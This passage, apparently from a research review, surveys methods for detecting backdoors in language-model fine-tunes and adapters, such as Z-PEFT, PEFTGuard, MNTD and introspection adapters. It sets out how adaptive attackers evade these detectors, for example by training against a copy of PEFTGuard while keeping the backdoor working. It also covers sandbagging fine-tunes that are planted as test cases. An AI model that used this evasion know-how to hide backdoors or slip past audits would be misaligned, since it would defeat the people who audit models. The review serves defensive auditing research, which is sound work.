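Pitzalis and colleagues ran a similar test with the same four news attacks on three detectors: their own spectral detector, *Z-PEFT*; PEFTGuard; and the earlier, five-feature version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. They trained each detector on three of the attacks and tested how well it ranked adapters with the fourth.

| Attack left out | *Z-PEFT* AUROC | PEFTGuard AUROC | Five-feature detector AUROC |
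|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare strings | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

The comparison puts PEFTGuard at a disadvantage, because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours. Sun and colleagues' repaired version of PEFTGuard averaged 0.96 on the same four attacks, slightly more than *Z-PEFT*. The results therefore show that a spectral summary can generalise about as well as the full weights with a small fraction of the computation, but not that it generalises better.

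The five-feature detector did poorly even when it trained and tested on the same attack. Its AUROC was 0.45 for rare strings, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for the biblical style. It reads a single layer, and the adapters on which the later version made no errors had all their changes at that layer. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test the later version, but their results show that a detector of this type can fail on other people's adapters even after training on them.

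Pitzalis and colleagues then trained *Z-PEFT* on a much more varied collection, with several tasks, six attacks, five ways of training adapters and ranks from 8 to 2048, but the variety did not reliably help. The AUROC for the unseen news attacks was between 0.88 and 1.00, slightly higher than before for two attacks and slightly lower for two. For adapters that produce toxic text after one strange word, the AUROC was only 0.635, although the training collection included adapters that produce toxic text after a different trigger. When the collection also included examples of the strange-word attack, the AUROC on new adapters of that kind was 1. *Z-PEFT* has thus learned something common to several recipes but not to all of them.

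Detectors can also fail to recognise a familiar attack if the attacker trains the adapter differently. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix's update during training. When Pitzalis and colleagues left AdaLoRA adapters out of the training set, *Z-PEFT*'s AUROC on them was 0.263, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while for each of the other four methods it was at least 0.99. PEFTGuard, trained only on ordinary LoRA adapters, had an AUROC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA, which means that it gave every clean adapter a higher backdoor score than every backdoored one.

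An auditor who knew this could reverse the scores, but discovering it requires labelled AdaLoRA adapters, and both detectors work perfectly when those are included in training. The backdoors in these adapters were weak, succeeding on only 11 per cent of triggered inputs, but weakness alone should push the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than zero. Both detectors probably rely on features that both the backdoor and the training method affect. Rank mattered much less, and *Z-PEFT* scored at least 0.96 on every rank left out of its training.

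### Learning only from harmless defects

If detectors learn the attack methods in their training set, one remedy is to train them without backdoors. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the weights of other networks and answer questions about them. These were toy networks with one layer and about 2,000 weights, excluding word embeddings, and each sorted four-token sequences into ten classes.

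The language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, takes the weights as input, followed by a question such as "Does this model have dead neurons in its MLP?" (the MLP is the part of each layer that processes every position separately). A learned linear map turns each row of a weight matrix into a vector the same size as the language model's token vectors, and a second vector added to it identifies the matrix the row came from. The language model chooses its answer from a fixed list of short answers.

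Kabra and colleagues trained this "oracle" on about 4,400 networks. Some were normal, and others had a deliberate defect, such as dead neurons, random noise, enlarged attention matrices or one added strong direction. To look for a backdoor, they asked it 13 questions about the weights, measured how much more likely the oracle was to give the suspicious answer than the normal one, and combined the results. One clean network scored −55.5 and one obvious backdoor scored +93.5. Another backdoor, which had barely changed the weights, scored −56.5, so the oracle missed it.

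In one of the harmless defects, the network learns to choose a certain class whenever a certain token appears, at any position. Kabra and colleagues describe this defect as the closest benign counterpart to a backdoor, but a one-token backdoor does much the same thing. So although the oracle had not been trained on the attacks in the test, it had been trained on something similar.

The study tested four kinds of backdoor, all with a single-token trigger. In the plain kind, the trigger was the first token, so attention had to carry its effect to the end of the sequence. In another kind, the trigger was the last token, and its effect largely bypassed attention. The faint kind gave the backdoor one-fiftieth of the usual weight in training, and typically worked on 40 to 90 per cent of triggered inputs. For the disguised kind, training also pushed the statistics that simple detectors measure towards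 their normal values. One comparison detector used the overall size of the weights, and the other used a hand-made statistic that combines the size and singular values of two attention matrices.

| Kind of backdoor | Overall size AUROC | Attention statistic AUROC | Oracle AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Disguised | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
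| Faint | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The attention statistic was slightly better than the oracle on plain backdoors, which it was designed to detect, but no better than chance on faint ones or those with the trigger at the end. The oracle was always clearly better than chance, though never excellent. Small differences in the table mean little because the test had only 50 backdoored networks, about a dozen of each of four kinds, but the oracle's advantage on faint backdoors is too large to be noise. The disguised backdoors are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they were trained to evade the simple statistics and not the oracle.

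Across the mixed set, the oracle's AUROC was 0.81. On plain backdoors alone, the easiest kind to detect, it averaged 0.93 over five runs. At a threshold where it caught 94 per cent of these backdoors, it also wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean networks.

In a related experiment, Kabra and colleagues started the oracle's weight-reading layers from earlier training, in which the same language model had learned to work out a toy network's output from its weights. The model did the multiplications while ordinary code handled the steps between them, and it was right 99 per cent of the time on new networks. Starting from that training raised the AUROC from 0.889 to 0.974 on plain backdoors, but lowered it to 0.566 when the trigger was at the end and to 0.496 on faint backdoors.

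The oracle is the best evidence here that a detector can work without examples of the attack. It has learned which weights look abnormal, especially in the attention matrices, and Kabra and colleagues say that it detects statistical correlates of backdoors rather than their mechanism. The oracle would presumably also flag a harmless network with one of the defects it was trained on, and a public repository may contain many oddly trained models. Kabra and colleagues did not train a smaller detector on the same defects for comparison, so it is also unclear whether the language model is necessary.

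The method also can't yet handle realistic models. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in the weights directly would become impractical beyond a few million weights, and a rank-16 adapter for just the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B has 8.4 million.

### Setting the threshold from clean models

A detector that needs no backdoored examples still needs a threshold, and the natural choice is the highest score among known clean models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* shows that such a threshold can apply only narrowly. Its best statistic for Qwen 2.5 1.5B is the standard deviation, across 196 matrices, of the size of the adapter's update to each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. A high value means that the adapter changed some matrices much more than others. All the adapters do the same task, and all the backdoored ones have the same trigger.

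| Base model and adapter rank | Clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | Backdoored adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, rank 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rank 16 | 5.78–6.32 | 5.73–6.42 | 0.645 |

At each rank, the statistic perfectly separates the smaller model's backdoored adapters from its clean ones. But the rank-16 threshold of 10.52 would miss every backdoor at rank 8 and flag every clean adapter at rank 32. An auditor can easily fix this by setting a separate threshold for each rank, since adapter files normally record their rank.

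Recalibration does not help with the 7B model, where the clean and backdoored ranges overlap almost completely. None of the 19 statistics in the study had an AUROC above 0.70 on that model. The random seed, which determines an adapter's starting values and the order of its training data, affected the 7B statistic more than the backdoor did. The backdoor shifted the average by only about a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation on the 7B model, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller model.

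For a third base model, Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic scored 0.556, but four others, including the average size of the updates, scored 1.000. These scores come from only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A statistic unrelated to backdoors would separate two groups of three perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10 per cent of the time, so trying many statistics makes a perfect score by chance fairly likely. With the 4 clean and 30 backdoored adapters of the original test, the chance for a single statistic is about 1 in 23,000. The original finding is therefore real, but it applies to one base model and one task, and the uneven size of an adapter's changes is not a general sign of backdoors.

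Khilar also sets the threshold from clean models. The score is based on how far a token stands out in the suspect model's weight difference compared with clean fine-tunes of the same base. A threshold at the highest clean score caught every backdoor in the paper, but it also flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and exceeded the threshold by about 5 per cent. Rescaling each weight difference to the typical size for clean models removed the two false alarms without missing any backdoors.

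Khilar developed the method on SmolLM2, but it also worked on GPT-2 and Qwen, by smaller margins. Backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2, 1.96 to 6.95 times on GPT-2, and 1.34 to 4.52 times on Qwen. The Qwen threshold came from a single clean model.

One clean model is very few for setting a threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among n clean models, a new clean model from the same population exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to score highest. That is 50 per cent with one clean model and 20 per cent with the four used to set the rank-16 threshold for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. An expected false positive rate of 1 per cent requires 99 clean models. These must also resemble the clean models that the auditor will meet in practice, and Khilar's two false alarms show that a different learning rate can be enough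 to break that condition.

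## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

Most of the attacks that detectors miss were not designed to evade detection. An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and fine-tunes the model to evade it, should be harder to catch. The history of image classifiers gives some idea of how much harder.

An attacker can make an image classifier fail by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against this, all from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its defence held up even when the attacker had full access to it. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the defences completely and a seventh partially, while staying within the limits the original papers had set for the attacker.

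Seven of the nine defences shared a weakness. The usual attack follows the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. These defences made the gradient useless, so the usual attack failed. But the harmful changes still existed, and an attacker who understood the defence could find them another way. Against such attacks, six of the seven defences were right on 0 to 9 per cent of images, and the seventh on 55 per cent. The other two defences had trained their classifiers on attacked images. They did better than those six, but were right on only 47 and 15 per cent.

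Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attackers, but this helped less than one might hope. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen later defences whose developers had all attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so surviving a standard list of attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does.

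An attacker can try to fool a meta-classifier much as they would an image classifier, by altering its input, which here is a whole model. If anything, the attacker has more freedom. In a typical test on small photographs, the attacker could change each of 3,072 numbers by about 3 per cent of its range. An adapter can have millions of numbers, and the attacker can change them by any amount, as long as the adapter still performs its task and the backdoor still works.

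### MNTD and its randomised repair

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD, which classifies a model's answers to ten trained probe inputs, against an attacker who knows everything about the detector, including the probes and the classifier's parameters. This attacker also controls the backdoored model's training and can train it to look clean to MNTD. The resulting models always evaded detection, while their normal accuracy and the backdoor's success rate hardly fell.

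The defender could simply keep the classifier's parameters secret. Xu and colleagues wanted a defence that would work even if the attacker knew the whole method, so they added a random choice that the defender makes afresh for each audit. In the ordinary version, training adjusts the probes X and the classifier's parameters θ together to make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ L(C(fᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ)

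Here fᵢ(X) stands for shadow model i's answers to the ten probes, C is the classifier, bᵢ is the correct label (clean or backdoored), and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. In the randomised version, the defender draws θ from a normal distribution, freezes it, and trains only the probes.

A classifier with random parameters θ can still detect backdoors because it is a fixed formula that turns a model's outputs into a score. With suitable probes, clean and backdoored models score differently. Each draw of θ leads to its own set of probes, so an attacker who doesn't know the draw doesn't know which probes the defender will use.

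The randomised version adds little work because nearly all of the preparation time goes into the shadow models, which the defender can reuse. For handwritten digits, training the ordinary classifier and its probes takes about two minutes, and the randomised version repeats a similar step for each new draw. The defender can also use one draw to check a whole batch of suspect models.

To test the repair, Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the detection method but not the detector's randomly drawn parameters and probes. This attacker builds a substitute detector with its own random parameters and probes, and trains the backdoored model so that the substitute classifies it as clean. The table gives the AUROC, with separate rows for small patch triggers and for faint triggers blended over the whole input.

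| Task and trigger | Ordinary MNTD, no evasion | Randomised MNTD, no evasion | Randomised MNTD, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, patch | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Handwritten digits, blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Small photographs, patch | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Small photographs, blended | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Speech commands, patch | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Speech commands, blended | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
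| Electricity use, patch | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Electricity use, blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews, added phrase | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Without an adaptive attacker, the randomised version scored between 0.84 and 0.9997, and on average it was almost as good as the ordinary version. Against the adaptive attacker, it scored between 0.76 and 0.97, while the ordinary version failed completely. The randomised version did worse under attack than without it on all nine tasks. Xu and colleagues write that detection sometimes improves under attack, but this is true only in comparison with the ordinary version, for patches in photographs and for film reviews.

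The repair works because the attacker has trained the model to give innocent-looking answers only to the stand-in's probes. The defender uses other probes, and the backdoor still affects the answers to those. However, the AUROC fell on every task, so training a model to evade one random classifier also makes it somewhat harder for the others to detect.

The protection depends on keeping the draw secret. Carlini and colleagues require a defender's secret to be small and easy to replace, and the draw is both, but whether anyone can extract it depends on how the defender runs the audits. A publisher who could submit many models against the same draw and see each one's score would gradually learn what scores well under that draw. Using one draw for a large batch saves time but increases this risk.

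Athalye and colleagues defeated some image defences that made random choices each time they ran. The attacker knew only the distribution of those choices, but could prepare for the whole range of them instead of for one. The attacker in the MNTD test prepared against a single stand-in, so we don't know how well the randomised version would do against somebody who prepared for many draws. The figures in the last column are therefore best read as upper limits.

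### A contest that required working backdoors

A backdoored model that evades a detector is harmless if its backdoor no longer works, so a test of evasion should count only models whose backdoors still work. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with such a rule. In one track, each team submitted 200 backdoored networks that recognise handwritten digits, and the backdoors had to succeed on more than 97 per cent of triggered images.

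The organisers then ran three detectors, including MNTD, and judged each team by the highest AUROC among the three. The teams controlled the training of their networks and had the code for MNTD. The detectors also had an advantage, because the organisers trained MNTD on labelled examples from each team's own submission. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.941 against ordinary backdoors, but 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542 against the three best teams' networks, which is little or no better than guessing. An attacker with this much control could evade these detectors and keep a working backdoor.

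In the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to make new networks with evasive backdoors and mixed them with an equal number of clean networks, 1,000 in all. Other teams then acted as defenders and tried to tell the two kinds apart.

| Detector | AUROC on evasive backdoors |
|---|---|
| Best new detector (two teams tied) | 1.000 |
| Third-placed team | 0.997 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.603 |
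| MNTD | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.490 |

Neural Cleanse and ABS, both established detectors, served as baselines alongside MNTD. The evasive backdoors still defeated MNTD, but the new detectors found them almost perfectly. The backdoors had therefore left clear traces in parts of the networks that the older detectors didn't examine.

A separate detection track had a similar result. It used 3,000 networks trained on four image datasets, and the organisers had trained the backdoored ones to resemble clean networks. The best established detector had an AUROC of 0.737, while the three winning teams, who had labelled examples to train on, scored between 0.995 and 0.9998.

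The rounds suggest that whoever moves last tends to win. In the final round the attack was already fixed, so its inventors could not respond to the new detectors. The order is usually reversed with a downloaded fine-tune, because the auditor's tool is public and the stranger can test a fine-tune against it before publishing. An auditor can move last by building a new detector after the fine-tune appears, but that requires examples of evasive backdoors like the stranger's, which an auditor is unlikely to have. Updating an existing detector may not be enough either. In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024) found that an adaptive attacker still evaded MNTD and three other detectors that judge models by their outputs, even when the detectors were retrained in response.

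### Does evading PEFTGuard ruin the backdoor?

The detectors in those tests mostly classify a model by its behaviour. PEFTGuard instead examines an adapter's weights directly, and Sun and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade it by altering those weights after training. They used backdoored Llama-2-7B adapters that label film reviews as positive or negative.

An attacker who knew nothing about PEFTGuard and just added random noise to the adapters never fooled it, even with noise that cut normal accuracy from 97 to 65 per cent. The second attacker knew enough to train a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data with the same settings, calculate which changes to the adapters would make the copy classify them as clean, and then submit the altered adapters to the original. Sun and colleagues tried several ways of calculating the changes, each at different strengths. The table shows some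 of the results.

| Change to the adapter | Normal accuracy | Backdoor success | Adapters that evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Strongest random noise | 64.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Simple method, strong | 44.9% | 13.9% | 92% |
| Refined method, weak | 97.1% | 98.3% | 16% |
| Refined method, middle | 97.1% | 79.1% | 65% |
| Refined method, strong | 96.9% | 45.5% | 100% |

Sun and colleagues argue that PEFTGuard is robust because changes large enough to evade it seriously damage the attacker's adapter. This holds for the simple method. At the strength that evaded detection 92 per cent of the time, it left an adapter that did its job badly and had almost no backdoor.

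With the refined method at middle strength, 65 per cent of the adapters evaded the detector, the backdoor worked on 79 per cent of triggered inputs on average, and normal accuracy did not change. At full strength, every adapter evaded the detector and normal accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so a user trying out such an adapter would notice nothing wrong. The backdoor became less reliable but still worked on 45.5 per cent of triggered inputs on average.

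The danger from the altered adapters depends on what share of them both evade PEFTGuard and keep a working backdoor, which these averages don't show. A broken backdoor reduces the threat if the adapter evades detection, but makes no difference if PEFTGuard catches the adapter anyway. Sun and colleagues don't report this joint rate, but their table puts limits on it.

At the middle strength, 65 per cent of adapters evade PEFTGuard, and the backdoor works on an average of 79.1 per cent of triggered inputs. If the two averages cover the same adapters, the chance that a randomly chosen adapter passes the detector and then misbehaves on a given triggered input is between about 44 and 65 per cent. The chance is lowest (65 + 79.1 − 100) when all the backdoor failures are in adapters that evaded detection, and highest when they are all in adapters that PEFTGuard caught.

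At full strength, every adapter evades, so the joint rate depends only on how the backdoor's successes are distributed. An average of 45.5 per cent could mean that every backdoor works a little less than half the time, or that nearly half of the backdoors always work and the rest never do. The standard deviation across adapters would be close to zero in the first case and 0.498 in the second, the largest value possible with that average. The reported standard deviation is 0.481, close to the second case.

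Each backdoor therefore tended to work on either nearly all triggered inputs or almost none. If the reported spread is a standard deviation across adapters, as it appears to be, it implies that at least about 40 per cent of the adapters had a backdoor that worked on most triggered inputs. All of these also evaded PEFTGuard and kept almost all of their normal accuracy.

In Sun and colleagues' threat model, the attacker checks whether each backdoor works before releasing the adapter, and so doesn't have to publish the failures. At a joint rate of 40 per cent, the attacker has to make about two and a half adapters for each one worth publishing. That is some extra work, but not much, so the table is better evidence against PEFTGuard's robustness than for it.

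The attacker trained a separate classifier in the same way as the defender's and never used the defender's, so keeping PEFTGuard's weights secret would not have prevented the evasion. Classifiers trained on the same data with the same settings tend to make similar mistakes. MNTD's random draw seems to protect better because the defender deliberately makes each classifier different. Sun and colleagues did not test a randomised version of PEFTGuard, or one retrained on altered adapters.

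They also did not test what is probably the most dangerous attacker, one who controls training. They made all their changes after training, when the backdoor was already in place and any large change could break it. The attackers who defeated MNTD controlled training, so they could aim for both a working backdoor and a clean verdict, and their backdoors remained almost fully effective. An adapter's publisher has the same control. A test of this attacker would be more informative if it followed the contest's rule and counted an adapter as a success only when it evades the detector, performs its normal task and has a backdoor that works above a stated rate.

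### Newer detectors without an adaptive test

Some of the best scores of 2026 come from detectors that have not been tested against an adaptive attacker. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list adaptive adversaries as future work for their spectral detector. Its statistics are published, so an attacker would know which numbers have to look normal. The closest thing to such a test is on toy networks, where Kabra and colleagues disguised backdoors in a way that made a simple statistic less accurate.

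*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* assumes a strong attacker who can choose the training data, objective and stopping point, and can test the adapter before publishing it. But its experiments use only ordinary data poisoning to plant backdoors, and the paper acknowledges that its threat model is static. Among the rank-16 adapters for the smaller Qwen model, the lowest backdoored score on the paper's weight statistic was only about 1 per cent above the highest clean one. That gap is enough for a perfect AUROC when nobody is trying to evade detection, but an attacker who reduced the statistic even slightly could move some backdoored adapters below the threshold.

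The same paper's second detector shows how much an attacker might gain from knowing the test. The adapters are supposed to recognise malicious instructions in prompts, but the backdoor makes them call such a prompt harmless when a trigger phrase comes first. The detector puts about 40 phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often each one makes the adapter answer "harmless". One statistic is the average of these rates, and another is how far the highest rate exceeds that average.

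This worked well for the paper's main trigger. Even when the list contained no close relative of the trigger, the detector caught 83 to 87 per cent of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms, because the backdoor also responded weakly to some other phrases on the list. A different trigger gave a worse result:

| Adapter | Best phrase above average | Average over all phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.029 | 0.004 |
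| Backdoored, first seed | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Backdoored, second seed | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Backdoored, third seed | 0.031 | 0.019 |

When the list contained neither the trigger nor a close variant, the first statistic could no longer separate the three backdoored adapters from the clean one. The second statistic still flagged two of the three, and the other was exactly at the threshold of 0.008. When the list did contain the trigger or a close variant, the first statistic was between 0.62 and 0.83 for all three, and the detector caught them easily.

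Nobody chose the second trigger to evade the list, but the paper notes that an attacker who knew the usual lists could choose a trigger outside them. An auditor can make this harder by writing a new list for each audit and keeping it private, much as MNTD's defender draws a new classifier. The secret would again be small and easy to replace, but it would protect less than MNTD's random draw. MNTD's probes come from training on many backdoored models, while a list detects only triggers that resemble one of its phrases.

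## How do learned describers turn weights into sentences?

Like most detectors, describers learn from examples. Each example is a fine-tune paired with a correct description of what the fine-tuning taught.

Few such pairs already exist, so researchers make their own. They choose what a fine-tune should learn and then train it, which is much easier than working out what an unknown fine-tune has learned. Goel and colleagues made thousands of pairs this way for Diff Interpretation Tuning, the method behind their topic-naming tool. To get a fine-tune whose correct description is "Harry Potter", they prompted an ordinary language model to answer questions as a Harry Potter fan, collected the answers, and trained the base model on them.

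### One adapter for many fine-tunes

The describer is a single adapter, A, that has to work on every fine-tune. During training, the researchers add A to one fine-tune after another, ask "What topic were you trained on?" and adjust A so that the correct answer becomes more probable. The fine-tunes themselves stay frozen. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q; M + Δᵢ + A)

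Here M is the base model, Δᵢ is the weight difference of fine-tune i, q is the question and yᵢ is the correct answer. The probability p is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Each answer adds −ln p to the sum, so an answer with a probability of 1 adds nothing. If the combined model gives "Harry" a probability of 0.5 and then "Potter" 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4 and adds −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

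The question and the describer are the same in every example, so the describer has to use the weight difference Δᵢ to answer "Harry Potter" for one and "basketball" for another. It could do that by memorising the training fine-tunes, so a fair test needs topics it has not seen.

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with its own topic hidden behind a random three-digit code. They trained a rank-16 describer on 4,660 of them. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the describer scored 4.76 out of 5 on the other 100. Without it, those fine-tunes scored 1.21 when asked the same question.

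The describer also worked on adapters of higher rank. It was less reliable on full fine-tunes, doing well on Gemma3-4B but noticeably worse on Qwen3-4B. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, the describer still scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position.

In a second experiment, a new describer had to write whole sentences. Each fine-tune learned from 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline without stating it, and the describer had to produce that headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. This was better than having the fine-tune write a story and another model summarise it, because the stories contained details that the headline did not.

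### Where Diff Interpretation Tuning failed

Neither describer was any use on the other's task. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Describer | Fine-tunes with a hidden topic | Fine-tunes on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each describer had learned to report one kind of change. The format of the answers wasn't the problem, because Goel and colleagues had another model convert each answer into the form the other task required. An auditor who doesn't know what a fine-tune has learned wouldn't know which describer to use.

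The method also failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained describers to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and on each of five base models the describer was right on 0 of 100 test fine-tunes. Random guessing would be right about once in a thousand attempts.

Goel and colleagues tentatively suggest that triggers may be inherently harder to report than behaviour. They compare a backdoor to a short program that prints "yes" if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. A reader can see that the program may print "yes", but can't easily work out which input would make it do so. Similarly, a fine-tuned model has to recognise its trigger but never has to produce it. In a post about the work, Goel and colleagues also report learning artificial input vectors that made the two models behave alike, but these vectors didn't resemble the trigger.

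### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues kept the same loss and changed the training data. Their main base model, Llama 3.3, has 70 billion weights, and their fine-tunes cover eight families of behaviour instead of one.

| Family | Fine-tunes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
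| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless quirks |
| Sandbaggers | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The adapter used in most of the main tests was trained on the first six families (598 fine-tunes) because that mix gave the best overall results.

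If a fine-tune's own training examples stated its rule, such as "I always pick the cheapest home", the describer could learn the shortcut of making the fine-tune repeat a memorised sentence. To prevent this, Shenoy and colleagues filtered or rewrote examples that gave the behaviour away. They also varied the question, using about 100 wordings such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?"

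Training on correct answers does little to discourage a particular wrong one, so Shenoy and colleagues added a second training stage. They held out a tenth of the behaviours from the first stage, then had the describer write reports on the fine-tunes with those behaviours. A language model scored each report from 1 to 10 against the truth. They paired reports that scored at least 7 (y⁺) with reports that scored at least 2 points lower (y⁻). Some pairs contrasted the true description with a description of an unrelated behaviour.

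The describer learned from the pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose standard loss for one pair is

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is a report's current probability, p₀ is its probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the good report gains probability relative to the bad one. If the good report becomes twice as probable and the bad one half as probable, the bracketed term rises from 0 to ln 4, or about 1.39.

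This stage raised the verbalization rate on the families used in training and on unfamiliar models. Shenoy and colleagues think it works by suppressing invented reports. That is plausible, but the verbalization rate only counts correct reports on fine-tunes that have a planted behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the describer invents something about a harmless one. They also suggest that the second stage may help partly because it replaces training that had stopped being useful, since the first stage did nearly as well with only 40 per cent of the behaviours.

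### How accuracy grows with size and variety

To test the effect of size, Shenoy and colleagues trained describers for three Qwen3 models on the same five families, without the preference stage. On new behaviours from those families, the verbalization rate rose from 37.7 per cent with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. Without a describer, the rate stayed below 10 per cent at every size, so size alone did not produce the rise. Shenoy and colleagues consider size the main reason their adapters generalise better than Diff Interpretation Tuning.

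Training on more families of behaviours also helped. On the 14-billion-parameter model, describers trained on one family named 20.5 per cent of new behaviours from the training families, while one trained on seven named 64.4 per cent. But on models trained to conceal what they had learned, the rate stopped improving after five families.

These rates depend on a fairly generous grader. If a model gives very long answers when short ones would do, "I have issues with response length" counts as correct, although it doesn't state whether the answers are too long or too short. "I sometimes communicate poorly" does not count. A report graded correct may therefore give an auditor the right subject but not the details.

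One variant accepts more specific questions. Shenoy and colleagues trained it partly on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model had a particular behaviour. It correctly judged whether a given behaviour was the real one more than 90 per cent of the time. Auditors could use such a describer to check an existing suspicion.

Very small describers also work well. On the 14-billion model, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common as without a describer. A rank-1 adapter at one layer performed 68.9 per cent as well as rank-16 adapters on every layer. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the describer mostly brings out information the fine-tune already has in a usable form. They do not claim that the fine-tune is introspecting in a strict sense. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their describer interprets the weights or the activations, the temporary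 numbers a model computes while it processes text.

### Reading a fine-tune from outside

*LoRAcles*, a 2026 workshop paper, introduces describers that are separate language models. They take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them without running the suspect fine-tune.

The difficulty is putting weights into a form that a language model can process. Learned describers use the input and output directions of the simple pieces that make up a low-rank update. Some of these directions belong to the residual stream, the list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. The documentation for *LoRAcle*, a describer built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, explains how it uses them.

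For each of the model's 48 layers, a program finds the 16 strongest directions in the updates to each of seven groups of matrices. It keeps the input directions for matrices that read from the residual stream and the output directions for matrices that write to it. This gives 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 directions of 2,048 numbers each, the same length as the model's internal state for one token.

The reader's prompt contains 5,376 placeholder tokens, followed by a question. Near the start of the model, each placeholder's state h changes to

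h′ = h + ‖h‖d

where d is one of the directions, scaled to length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The later layers then process the altered states along with the question. The base model's own weights stay frozen, and a rank-256 adapter with about 214 million weights learns to produce the answer.

The directions leave out some information about the update. Each has length 1, so the reader's input shows which of a matrix's directions is strongest but not how strong it is. For the query, key and value matrices, the input shows what the update responds to but not what it does in response. But the directions depend only on the product BA, so they are the same however BA is split into B and A.

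### Training on documents

Planting a chosen behaviour in each training adapter takes a lot of work. *LoRAcles* avoids this step by training each adapter on a small set of ordinary documents, then training the reader to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights. This made it possible to use up to 100,000 adapters, compared with the few hundred fine-tunes used to train an introspection adapter.

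In the published training data for *LoRAcles*, each adapter was trained on 1 to 22 documents. One adapter's document gave advice on living with asthma, and the target answer to a question about that adapter mentions inhaler technique and mopping instead of sweeping. Other questions ask for a list of topics, a yes or no on whether the training covered dog adoption, or details of a particular underwater cave in the Bahamas.

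A reader could produce plausible answers without using the weights at all. The Qwen3-Coder version's developers tested for this by measuring how well it predicted the correct answers for 181 new adapters when given each adapter's own directions, random directions, or another adapter's directions. The losses were 1.80, 2.49 and 2.68 per token, equivalent to typical token probabilities of about 17, 8 and 7 per cent. The reader did best with the right directions, so it was using the weights. It did slightly worse with another adapter's directions than with random ones, presumably because it described that adapter instead.

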